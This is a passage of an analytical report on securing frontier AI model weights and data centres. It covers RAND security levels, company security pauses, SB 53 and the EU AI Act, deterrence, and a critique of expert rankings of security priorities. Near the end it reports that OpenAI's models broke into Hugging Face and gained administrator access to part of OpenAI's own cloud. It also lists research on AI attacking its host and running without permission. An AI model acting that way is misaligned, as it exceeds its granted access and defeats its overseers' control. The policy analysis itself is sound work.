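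Both efforts are meant to produce tools that developers could hold in reserve. The tools take years to develop but don't slow anyone's research until a company uses them. If preparation takes three years and the need becomes obvious only a year in advance, waiting until then leaves models exposed for two years. That is a good argument for paying for the preparation early, even for someone who thinks the need may never arise.

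But the option provides protection only if developers use it, and they will be most reluctant to do so when it matters most. A company with a strategically important model will want its researchers to use that model freely to build the next one.

*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), the pessimistic Gladstone AI report behind the $20,000 sabotage claim, drew on interviews with over 100 specialists, including former operatives who had run state cyber campaigns. It found severe vulnerabilities and unsolved problems, but concluded that America had to solve them. When Anthropic explained why it had rewritten its safety policy, it cited RAND's 2024 judgement that strong protection against states was "currently not possible" and would need help from the national security community. The company doubted that it could meet its own higher standards alone.

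RAND's 2024 judgement and its 2026 claim that a secure site can be built today conflict less than they seem to, because the 2026 claim is about a single-purpose building that runs a finished model on fixed software. At a working AI company, hundreds of people change code every day, and many of them need to experiment on the model itself. The optimists have a credible plan for securing the building, but only a research programme for securing the company.

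The natural way to test the claim would be to attack a pilot site. Nevo proposes quarterly exercises in which the National Security Agency (NSA), US Cyber Command and the CIA attack important AI systems using zero-days, physical intrusion and insider credentials. These would find flaws that commercial testers miss, but it would take years of failed attacks to provide strong evidence that a site is secure. If a site survived ten independent attacks in two and a half years, we could conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that each attack had less than a 26 per cent chance of success. Confidence in SL5 will therefore depend heavily on arguments about the design, at least for its first few years.

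### What security has cost in research speed

According to Free Press Journal, Rosen thinks better protection would require companies to isolate their systems from outside networks, control their supply chains more strictly and restrict what employees can access. She expects this to slow development, which is very plausible, but there is little evidence of how much.

The most detailed account is Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In April 2026 the company concluded that its exposure was growing faster than its defences, and it put security ahead of other work, including research where necessary. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers temporarily left model training to work on safeguards and security, and product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its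 old work, and most had done so by early summer. If all 150 engineers were away for ten weeks, the company gave up about 29 engineer-years of product work.

The effort reduced the number of accounts with standing access to weights or customer data, set the computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default, and made internal services verify each other's identity before communicating. These are substantial improvements, but they belong to the lower and middle levels of RAND's scale.

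OpenAI also paused its biggest training run for a few weeks to tighten security and run more safety tests after finding that its Astra model was extremely good at hacking, according to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026).

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks. The delay was meant to improve security and alignment, meaning how well the model's behaviour matches human intentions. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision and that the company would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied by January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Anthropic also moved more than 100 people from its main capabilities teams to alignment and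 security, and fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities (La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*). According to ynet, a spokesperson told the Financial Times that the company had strictly limited the use of its development computers.

Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. On those figures, the delay uses up between an eighth and a quarter of the lead over China. It also loses more progress than the same delay would have a year earlier, since Anthropic was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it was then, according to an estimate by the evaluation group METR.

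These are mostly one-off costs of catching up, and each mixes security with something else, such as alignment or reliability. Critics of isolation worry instead about the daily friction of working on a closed network, which would last as long as the network stayed closed. No developer has published a measurement of that friction, and nobody has run a frontier research programme at SL4 or SL5 where it could be measured.

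The missing number matters a great deal. Suppose isolation slows a developer's research by 10 per cent, so that it loses 1.2 months of progress in a year. If a theft would give a rival state nine months, isolation protects the developer's lead on balance if it cuts the yearly chance of such a theft by more than 13 percentage points. If research slows by 30 per cent, the threshold rises to 40 points, which few security measures could promise. (This counts only the lead over that state. Harm from misuse of the stolen model would lower the threshold, and a loss of ground to American competitors would raise it.)

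A developer could estimate fairly cheaply how much an isolated network slows research by moving some teams onto one for three months and comparing how many experiments they finish with the output of similar teams outside it. I'd guess the slowdown would vary widely with the kind of work, from barely noticeable for people who test finished models to immediately obvious for people who install new software every day.

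### What companies have promised and what the law requires

Competition makes even a modest slowdown hard for one company to accept. Nevo points out that a developer investing heavily in security falls behind if the others don't follow, and the companies' own policies reflect this. According to 80,000 Hours, OpenAI has said in its safety framework since 2025 that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

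The frameworks Nevo reviewed in 2025 called for modest security. Google DeepMind planned to use SL2 for models that could substantially increase someone's ability to cause mass casualties, although that level is meant to stop only professional opportunists. In Nevo's reading, OpenAI committed to no concrete security measures even for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely.

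Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is more specific and has a section on external review. For more advanced AI, the company also plans "moonshot R&D for security", ambitious projects to withstand the best-resourced attackers. But a company can rewrite its own policy, and review can be optional. As thezvi noted, the trust that elects most of Anthropic's board could have requested an outside review of the August risk report but did not.

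California's SB 53 turns some of these promises into legal duties. It requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework that includes how they protect unreleased weights from theft and tampering. A developer that breaks its own framework can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The law sets no minimum level of security and requires no outside audit, so a cautious legal department has a reason to promise little. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi pointed out that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for SB 53 alongside its main policy. He took this as a sign that companies will submit one document for the law and keep another for real use.

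Under SB 53, a developer has to report the theft of model weights as a critical safety incident only if the theft results in death or injury. If a state stole a model and ran it secretly, the developer would probably not have to report the theft.

The European Union goes somewhat further. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to provide adequate cybersecurity for the models and the physical infrastructure they run on, and the European Commission can enforce this with fines. The accompanying code of practice is voluntary, but following it is a recognised way to show compliance. Companies that sign it have to specify which attackers their security should stop. The list must include insiders and outsiders who don't work for a state, so a company can comply without claiming to keep out China. The code exempts any model that is less capable than one already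 available for download, which makes sense because a thief would gain little by stealing such a model.

METR (2025) published a template for a company safety framework based mainly on the code's safety and security chapter, with some material from SB 53. METR warned that it didn't believe the template was state of the art or reduced risks to acceptable levels. Complying with these rules on paper is evidently much easier than reaching SL4.

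In Congress, the Frontier Act was still pending in early December 2026, and no federal law of this kind was in force.

Anthropic (2026) proposed its own federal framework in June, which would count any theft of a covered model's weights, or malicious tampering with them, as a critical safety incident, even if no one was harmed. Developers would have to report serious incidents within 15 days and hire at least one independent evaluator within six months after the rules took effect (The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*). In November Amodei added that the government should be able to block models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. The mandatory testing he wants would include hired attackers trying to reach the weights and algorithmic secrets, according to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026),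 a hostile column that suggests the evaluators would be the company's allies.

| Rule or promise | What it requires on security | Binding? | Do outsiders check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | ASL-3, against attackers below state level; recommends SL4 for the industry | No | Sometimes, by arrangement |
| OpenAI's framework (2025) | No concrete measures, according to Nevo | No | Not required |
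| Google DeepMind's framework (2025) | SL2 for some dangerous models | No | Not required |
| EU AI Act and its code | Adequate cybersecurity; signatories name the attackers they aim to stop | The Act is; the code is voluntary | The Commission can demand documents and evaluate models |
| California's SB 53 | A published account of how the developer protects unreleased weights | Yes | No audit; the state can sue |
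| Frontier Act | Incident reports; the government could suspend work | Not yet law | The Commerce Department would |
| Anthropic's proposal | Reports of any weight theft; tests of the defences | Not law | Independent evaluators would |

None of the binding rules requires protection against a state. That may be right for now, because a law can't usefully demand what no company can achieve. But a law could require SL3, since RAND has published the controls and two leading developers are reportedly close to meeting it. A shared deadline would also stop any developer from gaining by waiting. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser who led intelligence operations at the NSA, told the Financial Times that the companies "should frankly be required to do a lot more" (Free Press Journal).

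### What a government would have to supply

A developer can pay for SL3 itself. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it went public in November 2026, so it could afford to introduce 262 controls. Above SL3, a developer also needs some things it can't buy.

Nevo recommends a dedicated programme to collect intelligence on threats to AI systems, with faster security clearances so that key people in industry can receive it. This programme should probably come first, because it would cost little compared with a new building and would not slow research.

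Staff vetting is more contentious. Nevo wants CISA and the Pentagon's counterintelligence agency to develop screening for people with access to sensitive AI systems. The nuclear industry offers a precedent, but he accepts that the plan may require changes to employment law. Developers could also lose some of their best researchers, many of whom come from abroad and might wait months for approval or never receive it. Screening only the people who can copy weights or change the systems that protect them would limit those losses.

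Facilities are by far the most expensive item. Nevo proposes starting with small government pilot facilities that can run models but not train them. These could also provide emergency secure housing for a model that turned out to be dangerous after training. Full-scale SL5 sites would follow, which the government would own and run with private partners, much as it does its national laboratories. He estimates the cost at tens of billions of dollars.

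That figure overstates the price of security, because much of the money would presumably buy chips, power equipment and buildings that developers need anyway. Nevo doesn't give the extra cost of making a planned site secure, which would be the useful figure. If it made up 10 per cent of the cost of a $30 billion site, the public could pay that $3 billion and developers could cover the rest through ordinary rent.

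Philanthropists have already paid for some of the groundwork. RAND used gifts and grants to help fund its SL3 controls and its data centre design. That is a good use of such money because any developer can use the results.

Government help also carries a political risk. In *Locked Down*, Leicht expects the American state to take increasing control of frontier AI for real security reasons. He worries that this will concentrate power in intelligence agencies or political appointees, and argues for security measures that also distribute some of that power. If a government owned the only buildings secure enough for the best models, it could decide who used those models. Publishing the building designs and letting private operators build to the same standard would reduce that danger, though operators would still depend on the state for clearances and intelligence.

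### Deterring an attack

If nobody can reliably keep a state out, a government might try to deter it from attacking. Ordinary deterrence, such as sanctions or retaliation in kind, works poorly against theft because the victim has to discover the theft and prove who did it. If victims discovered half of all thefts in time for a response to matter, and could confidently name the culprit in half of those cases, only one theft in four would bring a penalty. The penalty would then have to be four times the thief's gain from a theft just to cancel the expected benefit.

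Another approach is to make stolen weights less useful. A state with few advanced chips could still run a stolen model, but for fewer users and fewer simultaneous attacks. Amodei has asked Congress to restrain China by passing three bills on chips and chipmaking equipment (Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security), which thezvi also supports.

The most ambitious deterrence proposal is mutual assured AI malfunction. If one power tried to use AI to dominate the others, its rivals would sabotage the project, and each power would hold back because it expected this. Threats of sabotage would not restrain terrorists, so the proposal relies on strong protection of weights to keep dangerous models out of their hands. Defences at SL3 or SL4 would provide much of that protection, even if the top states could still break in.

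The two parts of the proposal conflict at SL5. The threat of sabotage deters only if sabotage is likely to succeed, and a data centre that kept out every thief would also be harder for a rival to tamper with from inside. RAND's design protects the secrecy and integrity of the model, but a rival could still attack the power supply. A government that adopted both policies would therefore spend billions to protect its models from theft while deliberately leaving its electrical transformers exposed, which would be hard to explain to the hospitals and banks that relied on the same site.

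## How experts rank the priorities

Developers and governments can't pay for every defence at once, so several groups have asked specialists what should come first. Gekker and colleagues, mainly from the security company Irregular and RAND, published the fullest answer in July 2026. Their experts ranked a national strategy for deterring state attackers first for importance and a free library of security resources first for cost-effectiveness. Both results depend on small scoring choices, so the broad pattern is more reliable than the exact order.

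### How Irregular and RAND built their lists

The researchers invited 30 people to scoping interviews and spoke to five: one from the US government, one from the British government, one from industry and two from nonprofits. They drew on the interviews to draft a preliminary list of 60 projects. Next, 14 people attended a workshop: seven from industry, four from government and three from civil society. The participants suggested more projects, the researchers removed duplicates, and the participants then rated the importance of the resulting 68 projects from 1 to 5.

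Seven other experts then scored how much effort each project would take, counting coordination and organisational difficulty as well as money. Finally, two researchers searched public sources for existing work on each project. They left out anything too small to make substantial progress, such as student projects and hackathon demonstrations.

Before averaging the importance ratings, the team converted them to a stretched scale. A 1 became –10, a 2 became 0, a 3 became 1, a 4 became 10 and a 5 became 100. The team says these numbers reflect the wording of the raters' guide. The table lists the ten highest-scoring projects. The plain averages in the third column are not in the agenda, but they can be calculated from the published scores and standard deviations.

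| Project | Importance on the stretched scale | Plain average, 1 to 5 | Cost-effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| National strategy to deter theft and sabotage by states | 46.89 | 4.00 | 0.18 |
| Government intelligence on threats, shared with AI labs | 46.75 | 4.33 | 0.14 |
| Permission frameworks for AI agents | 46.00 | 4.25 | 0.03 |
| Confidential computing | 42.73 | 4.36 | 0.02 |
| AI that writes more secure code | 41.00 | 4.09 | 0.12 |
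| Public-private partnerships for large security investments | 38.50 | 4.17 | 0.17 |
| Better channels for sharing information across industry and government | 37.89 | 4.00 | 0.08 |
| Auditing protocols for AI companies and systems | 36.83 | 3.83 | 1.74 |
| Tamper-proof module for weights | 35.54 | 4.00 | 0.03 |
| Provable limits on what an AI system can do | 35.20 | 4.10 | 0.03 |

(The agenda's own list merges the two information-sharing projects, so everything below them moves up a place.)

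The 14 workshop participants rated short descriptions of projects. Individual specialists wrote the detailed proposals later, so a high rank does not mean that the participants endorsed the plan in the corresponding chapter.

### How much one vote can change

On the stretched scale, one 5 is worth ten 4s. A project that one person rates 5 and nine people rate 2 averages 10, the same as a project that all ten rate 4.

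Such a scale makes sense because a few projects may matter ten times as much as the rest, and a plain average can't show that when its highest value is only five times its lowest. But the scale also makes a small panel's results very sensitive to individual votes. If one of 14 raters changes a 4 to a 5, the project gains 90 points divided by 14, or about 6.4, which is more than the 4.2 points separating first place from fourth.

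The real sensitivity is greater, because participants could skip projects. The published figures for the deterrence strategy fit only one set of nine votes, with four 5s, two 4s, two 3s and a 2. Confidential computing received four 5s and seven 4s, yet it finished three places below the deterrence strategy. On this scale, an extra 4 lowers the average of any project that already has several 5s. If two of the people who gave confidential computing a 4 had skipped it, its score would have risen to 50 and it would have come first.

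With only nine raters, one vote can change a score by 10 points. If one of the four people who gave deterrence a 5 had given it a 4, it would have scored 36.89 and ranked seventh. By simple average, confidential computing ranks first of the ten and deterrence is tied for seventh.

A standard error roughly estimates how far an average would typically move if a different group of similar experts had voted. For the deterrence strategy it is about 17 points, while the whole top ten spans less than 12, so the order within the ten means very little. The ratings are better evidence that experts consider these projects more important than, for example, the resource library, which scored 8.75.

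### How the cost-effectiveness score works

The agenda calculates cost-effectiveness as follows:

cost-effectiveness = importance ÷ (effort × (existing efforts + 1))

The "+1" stands for the new project. If three groups already work on a problem, a fourth group's project counts for a quarter of the value. The next table gives the ten highest results, with each divisor calculated from the published scores.

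| Project | Cost-effectiveness | Importance | Divisor, about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Library of AI security resources | 2.29 | 8.75 | 4 |
| Auditing protocols | 1.74 | 36.83 | 21 |
| Specifications for top-tier red-teaming | 1.27 | 18.00 | 14 |
| AI-specific advice on incident response | 1.00 | 11.50 | 12 |
| Risk management framework for AI agents | 0.84 | 33.14 | 39 |
| Threat models of AI attacking its own host | 0.65 | 29.13 | 45 |
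| Protocols for reporting incidents | 0.59 | 32.50 | 55 |
| Technical security standards | 0.54 | 32.50 | 60 |
| Analysis linking AI's hacking abilities to effects on society | 0.53 | 13.18 | 25 |
| Agreed terminology | 0.51 | 15.20 | 30 |

(The agenda's own top ten leaves out auditing, which is already on the importance list, and adds government background checks, which came eleventh with 0.48.)

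Confidential computing has the lowest cost-effectiveness of the 20 projects with published scores. Its importance score of 42.73 and cost-effectiveness score of 0.02 imply a divisor of roughly 2,000 (about 1,700 to 2,850, allowing for rounding). That is around 100 times the divisor for auditing, which the experts considered slightly less important. Even if all 11 raters had given confidential computing a 5, its cost-effectiveness would have been only about 0.05, and it would have ranked seventeenth.

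Importance therefore has little influence on this list, which mostly ranks projects by how easy and how neglected they are. Across the 20 projects, the highest importance score is about five times the lowest, while the largest divisor is more than 400 times the smallest.

The agenda's appendices give neither the effort scale nor the counts of existing efforts. Gekker and colleagues say that the counts had the least influence of the three factors, so the effort scores must vary widely. Still, readers can't tell how much confidential computing's last-place ranking reflects the difficulty of the work and how much it reflects chipmakers already working on it. This matters to a funder because hard work needs a bigger budget, but if many companies are already doing it, the money would do more good elsewhere.

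The formula also gives every existing effort equal weight, so a ten-person start-up counts as much as Nvidia, and it leaves out the project's chance of success. These simplifications are tolerable for a small organisation choosing where to start, but much less suitable for a government or a cloud company, which could take on projects that no one else could.

The resource library's first place depends on one person's rating. Twelve people rated it and their plain average was 2.75, but a single 5 supplied 100 of its 105 points. If that person had given it a 4, its cost-effectiveness would have fallen to about 0.33, putting it eleventh or lower. The library would still lead if the formula used plain averages, because it takes so little effort. But plain averages favor low-effort projects, since even a worthless project gets one point.

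Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities* draws a more cautious conclusion, one that would hold even if a few votes changed. It describes the most cost-effective projects as shared foundations that the field lacks, and says that many of the most important projects are among the hardest to carry out.

### A survey of 53 specialists

O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, asked a larger group about 105 areas of technical research on AI reliability and security. They ran the survey for IAPS from December 2024 to March 2025. They invited 515 specialists, encouraged them to rate only the areas they knew, and received 53 responses.

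The survey defined its terms more concretely than the agenda did. Respondents rated an area's importance by how strongly they agreed that solving its core problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, defined as more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in economic damage. They rated its tractability by how strongly they agreed that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. Each area's "promise" score was the product of the two averages, with a maximum of 25.

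Forecasting and testing for dangerous capabilities took most of the top places. The main infrastructure topics scored well on importance but dropped in the ranking once the researchers multiplied importance by tractability.

| Research area | Importance | Tractability | People who rated it | Rank out of 76 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential computing and isolation | 4.57 | 3.43 | 7 | 23 |
| Weight security and key management | 4.50 | 3.25 | 4 | 31 |
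| Data centre security | 4.14 | 3.43 | 7 | 34 |
| Supply chain integrity | 4.57 | 3.00 | 6 to 7 | 41 |
| Access control and interface hardening | 4.75 | 2.75 | 4 | 44 |
| Detecting modified models or poisoned data | 4.00 | 3.00 | 4 | 52 |

(The researchers left out 29 areas that had too few ratings.)

Access control, for example, was joint third on importance but 44th overall, because respondents doubted that $10 million would be enough. Their doubt is unsurprising when a single AI data centre can cost $2 billion. O'Brien and colleagues accordingly recommend large, coordinated programmes on infrastructure security lasting two to five years. The survey could therefore support both heavy government spending on infrastructure security and a decision by a foundation with $10 million to fund something else.

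Too few people rated each infrastructure topic to support a precise order. If one of the four people who rated weight security had changed their tractability rating by one step, the topic would have moved from 31st to either 22nd or 42nd. Raters disagreed more about data centre security than about all but two of the other areas. Its average importance rating was high, at 4.14, but the published variance means that at least one of its seven raters rejected the claim that solving it would significantly reduce severe harm.

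Both panels rated confidential computing as very important and hard to advance. The survey covered only technical research, so it can't be used to check the workshop's ratings of deterrence or intelligence sharing. Among the survey respondents who described themselves, 84 per cent specialised in machine learning or computer science and only one worked primarily for a government. Four of the 14 workshop participants came from government, which may partly explain why national policy was rated so highly there.

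### Choosing without a vote

IAPS used another method in its report on data centres. It picked out the most urgent areas for improvement with three criteria:

- the threat is unique to AI hardware
- carrying out the attack takes the advanced capabilities of a state
- responsibility for the defence is spread across several vendors and providers.

These criteria led IAPS to prioritise side channels, tampering with hardware before installation, and the transfer of weights out of the data centre. The criteria are sensible for deciding what a government should fund, because ordinary security products won't address a threat that is unique to AI hardware, companies can't match a state alone, and nobody has a strong reason to pay for a defence that is partly someone else's responsibility.

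These three tests are much less useful for deciding what a company should fix first. A stolen staff password fails all three because it is an ordinary problem, a criminal can exploit it, and the employer can usually deal with it alone. Yet credentials featured in most of the known breaches of 2026. The second test can also lower an attack's priority just as the attack becomes more dangerous. This happens when an attack becomes cheap enough for criminals and no longer needs a state, as one physical attack on server memory did in 2025.

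The UK government's *Secure AI infrastructure* (2026) doesn't rank anything. It is a call for information from a joint research programme of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, the AI Security Institute and the National Cyber Security Centre. It lists eight areas that the programme may explore:

1. controlled gateways between systems with different levels of trust, adapted to AI
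2. secure start-up, identity and attestation for AI clusters
3. controls that hinder copying of weights and confirm that the approved ones are running
4. confidential computing that resists side channels and is easier to verify
5. advanced cryptography that exposes less data
6. monitoring of the fast links between accelerators, servers and storage
7. records of activity across a whole AI system, to help staff spot and investigate intrusions
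8. defences against queries that extract information about a model or its data.

The list follows the components of a data centre more closely than the agenda does, which may make it more useful to an engineer. It also covers both theft and tampering. The call mentions attackers who disrupt service, but its main question about risk covers only confidentiality and integrity. The eight areas do not include power, cooling or spare capacity.

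The government said it might change the areas in response to the answers it received. The Confidential Computing Consortium (2026), an industry body for a technology already on the list, was among the organisations that replied. Companies that build a technology are the best source on how mature it is and what it costs, but they are poor judges of whether it should come before something they don't sell. A call for information is therefore better for filling in the details of a programme than for setting its priorities.

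Another way to find priorities is to look for gaps in existing rules. The Foundation for American Innovation compared data centre standards with the needs of AI and found, for example, that the standards didn't define weights, checkpoints and training runs as critical data. It also found no common vocabulary for events such as the theft of weights or the sabotage of a training run. Agreed terminology is also on the agenda's cost-effectiveness list, so two different methods support that modest project. However, looking for gaps can turn up minor problems, and it can miss serious dangers that the standards have covered for years, such as loss of power.

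### Who does the ranking

Both panels were recruited through professional contacts or published work, and the field is small. Asher Brass Gershovich co-wrote both the agenda and IAPS's data centre report. Sella Nevo, a senior author of the agenda, led RAND's 2024 study of weights. Buck Shlegeris, who also co-wrote the agenda, appears in the acknowledgements of the IAPS survey. Such overlaps are normal and often helpful, but they make agreement between these documents weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected researchers would be.

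Some of the agenda's authors could also profit from its recommendations. Irregular sells red-teaming, security assessments and audits to AI developers and governments, and its researchers helped design the interviews and workshop. Auditing protocols and red-teaming specifications ranked second and third for cost-effectiveness. Another author co-founded Watertight AI, which makes tools for overseeing AI agents, and the agenda has a chapter on governing agents.

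Gekker and colleagues disclose all this in detail. RAND's peer reviewers had no financial interest in organisations that the recommendations could affect, and RAND asked them to check whether the method could favour the authors who did. The importance ratings don't appear to serve those authors' interests either, since the top two projects are jobs for governments. Bias is harder to rule out in the cost-effectiveness scores because they depend heavily on effort scores and counts that outsiders can't inspect. Publishing the effort scores and counts would largely resolve that doubt.

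A funder's view provides a partial check. Chaver, in *The AI Infrastructure Security Shortlist*, looked for important problems that too few people were working on. Chaver, who works for the grant-maker Coefficient Giving but was giving a personal opinion, chose five:

- keeping models secret and unaltered
- controlling who can use them, to prevent misuse
- verifying what computing hardware is doing
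- using AI workers safely when nobody can fully trust them
- preventing, detecting and responding to AI systems that run without permission.

Chaver estimated that about 120 people had significantly advanced this work with the largest risks in mind, equivalent to perhaps 40 to 60 working full-time. By comparison, the estimate for securing critical infrastructure was 150 to 200 people.

Chaver left out red-teaming because it already had plenty of money, talent and attention, which seems to conflict with the agenda. The conflict is probably smaller than it looks. The agenda proposes a specification for elite red-teaming, and writing one could be cheap and useful even if many companies already do the testing. Still, someone who read only the agenda's list might conclude that red-teaming in general was neglected. (Chaver called the research behind the shortlist "relatively shallow," so neither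 document settles the question.)

Larger panels are possible. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's results. The researchers recruited 272 experts through a public self-nomination form and their own contacts, and 214 completed all three rounds. The researchers also described each level of harm in detail so that raters would use the scale in the same way. With 214 raters, moving one vote from 4 to 5 on the agenda's scale would change a score by only 0.4 points. The study covered AI risks in general, though, and it might be hard to find 214 people who know enough about firmware or foreign intelligence services. A larger panel also wouldn't correct a mistake that most of its members share.

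### Projects and attack surfaces

The agenda's experts rated projects rather than attack surfaces, so even a perfect version of it would not show which surface matters most. Five of its ten most important projects would help protect every part of the infrastructure: deterrence, threat intelligence, information sharing, public-private partnerships and auditing. Two use hardware to protect weights, two limit what AI systems can do, and one improves software. Someone could cite this list to support almost any view about what to protect first. None of the 20 projects with published scores deals specifically with firmware, power supplies or poisoned data, though some of the other 48 may.

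The most dangerous attack surface and the best project can also be different things. Suppose attacks through stolen credentials have a 10 per cent chance each year of causing $1 billion of harm, and attacks on a building's power supply have a 1 per cent chance of causing $5 billion. The expected yearly harm is $100 million from credentials and $50 million from power. Now suppose that the same budget could prevent a tenth of the credential attacks or half of the power attacks. It would avoid $10 million of harm in the first case and $25 million in the second, so the money should go to power even though credentials are the bigger danger. (The figures are invented.)

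The security company Lava Labs has ranked surfaces directly, in a top ten described in SecurityWeek's *AI Data Centers Are Being Built Faster Than They Can Be Secured*. Tampering with firmware and hardware comes first, followed by:

2. weaknesses in networks and the links between chips
3. poor separation between customers
4. insecure management networks
5. compromised suppliers
6. insecure facility systems
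7. careless handling of data and other files
8. gaps in certification and in what providers disclose
9. insecure operational services
10. slow patching.

Lava Labs ordered these mainly by severity. The first five operate beneath the operating system, are hard to detect and can affect a whole cluster. The ranking supports putting hardware first, but it is one company's judgement. Defenders also need to know how likely each attack is. Lava Labs assesses that separately, so an attack can rank first even if it almost never happens. The list also places facility systems among the risks that are generally easier to recover from. That may be true of a hacked building-control computer, but it is much less true if the attacker uses the computer to destroy a transformer that takes years to replace.

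Events provide only a limited test of any of these rankings, partly because the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed public theft of weights. Other parts of the lists match later events fairly well. O'Brien and colleagues' respondents rated supply chain integrity as highly important about a year before criminals poisoned LiteLLM. The agenda's emphasis on agent permissions and on AI systems attacking their hosts looks well judged after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face and then gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own cloud. But such successes are easy to find afterwards in lists of 68 projects and 105 research areas. Future panels could make their judgments easier to test by also giving probabilities, such as the chance that a poisoned software package will reach a frontier developer's training systems within two years.
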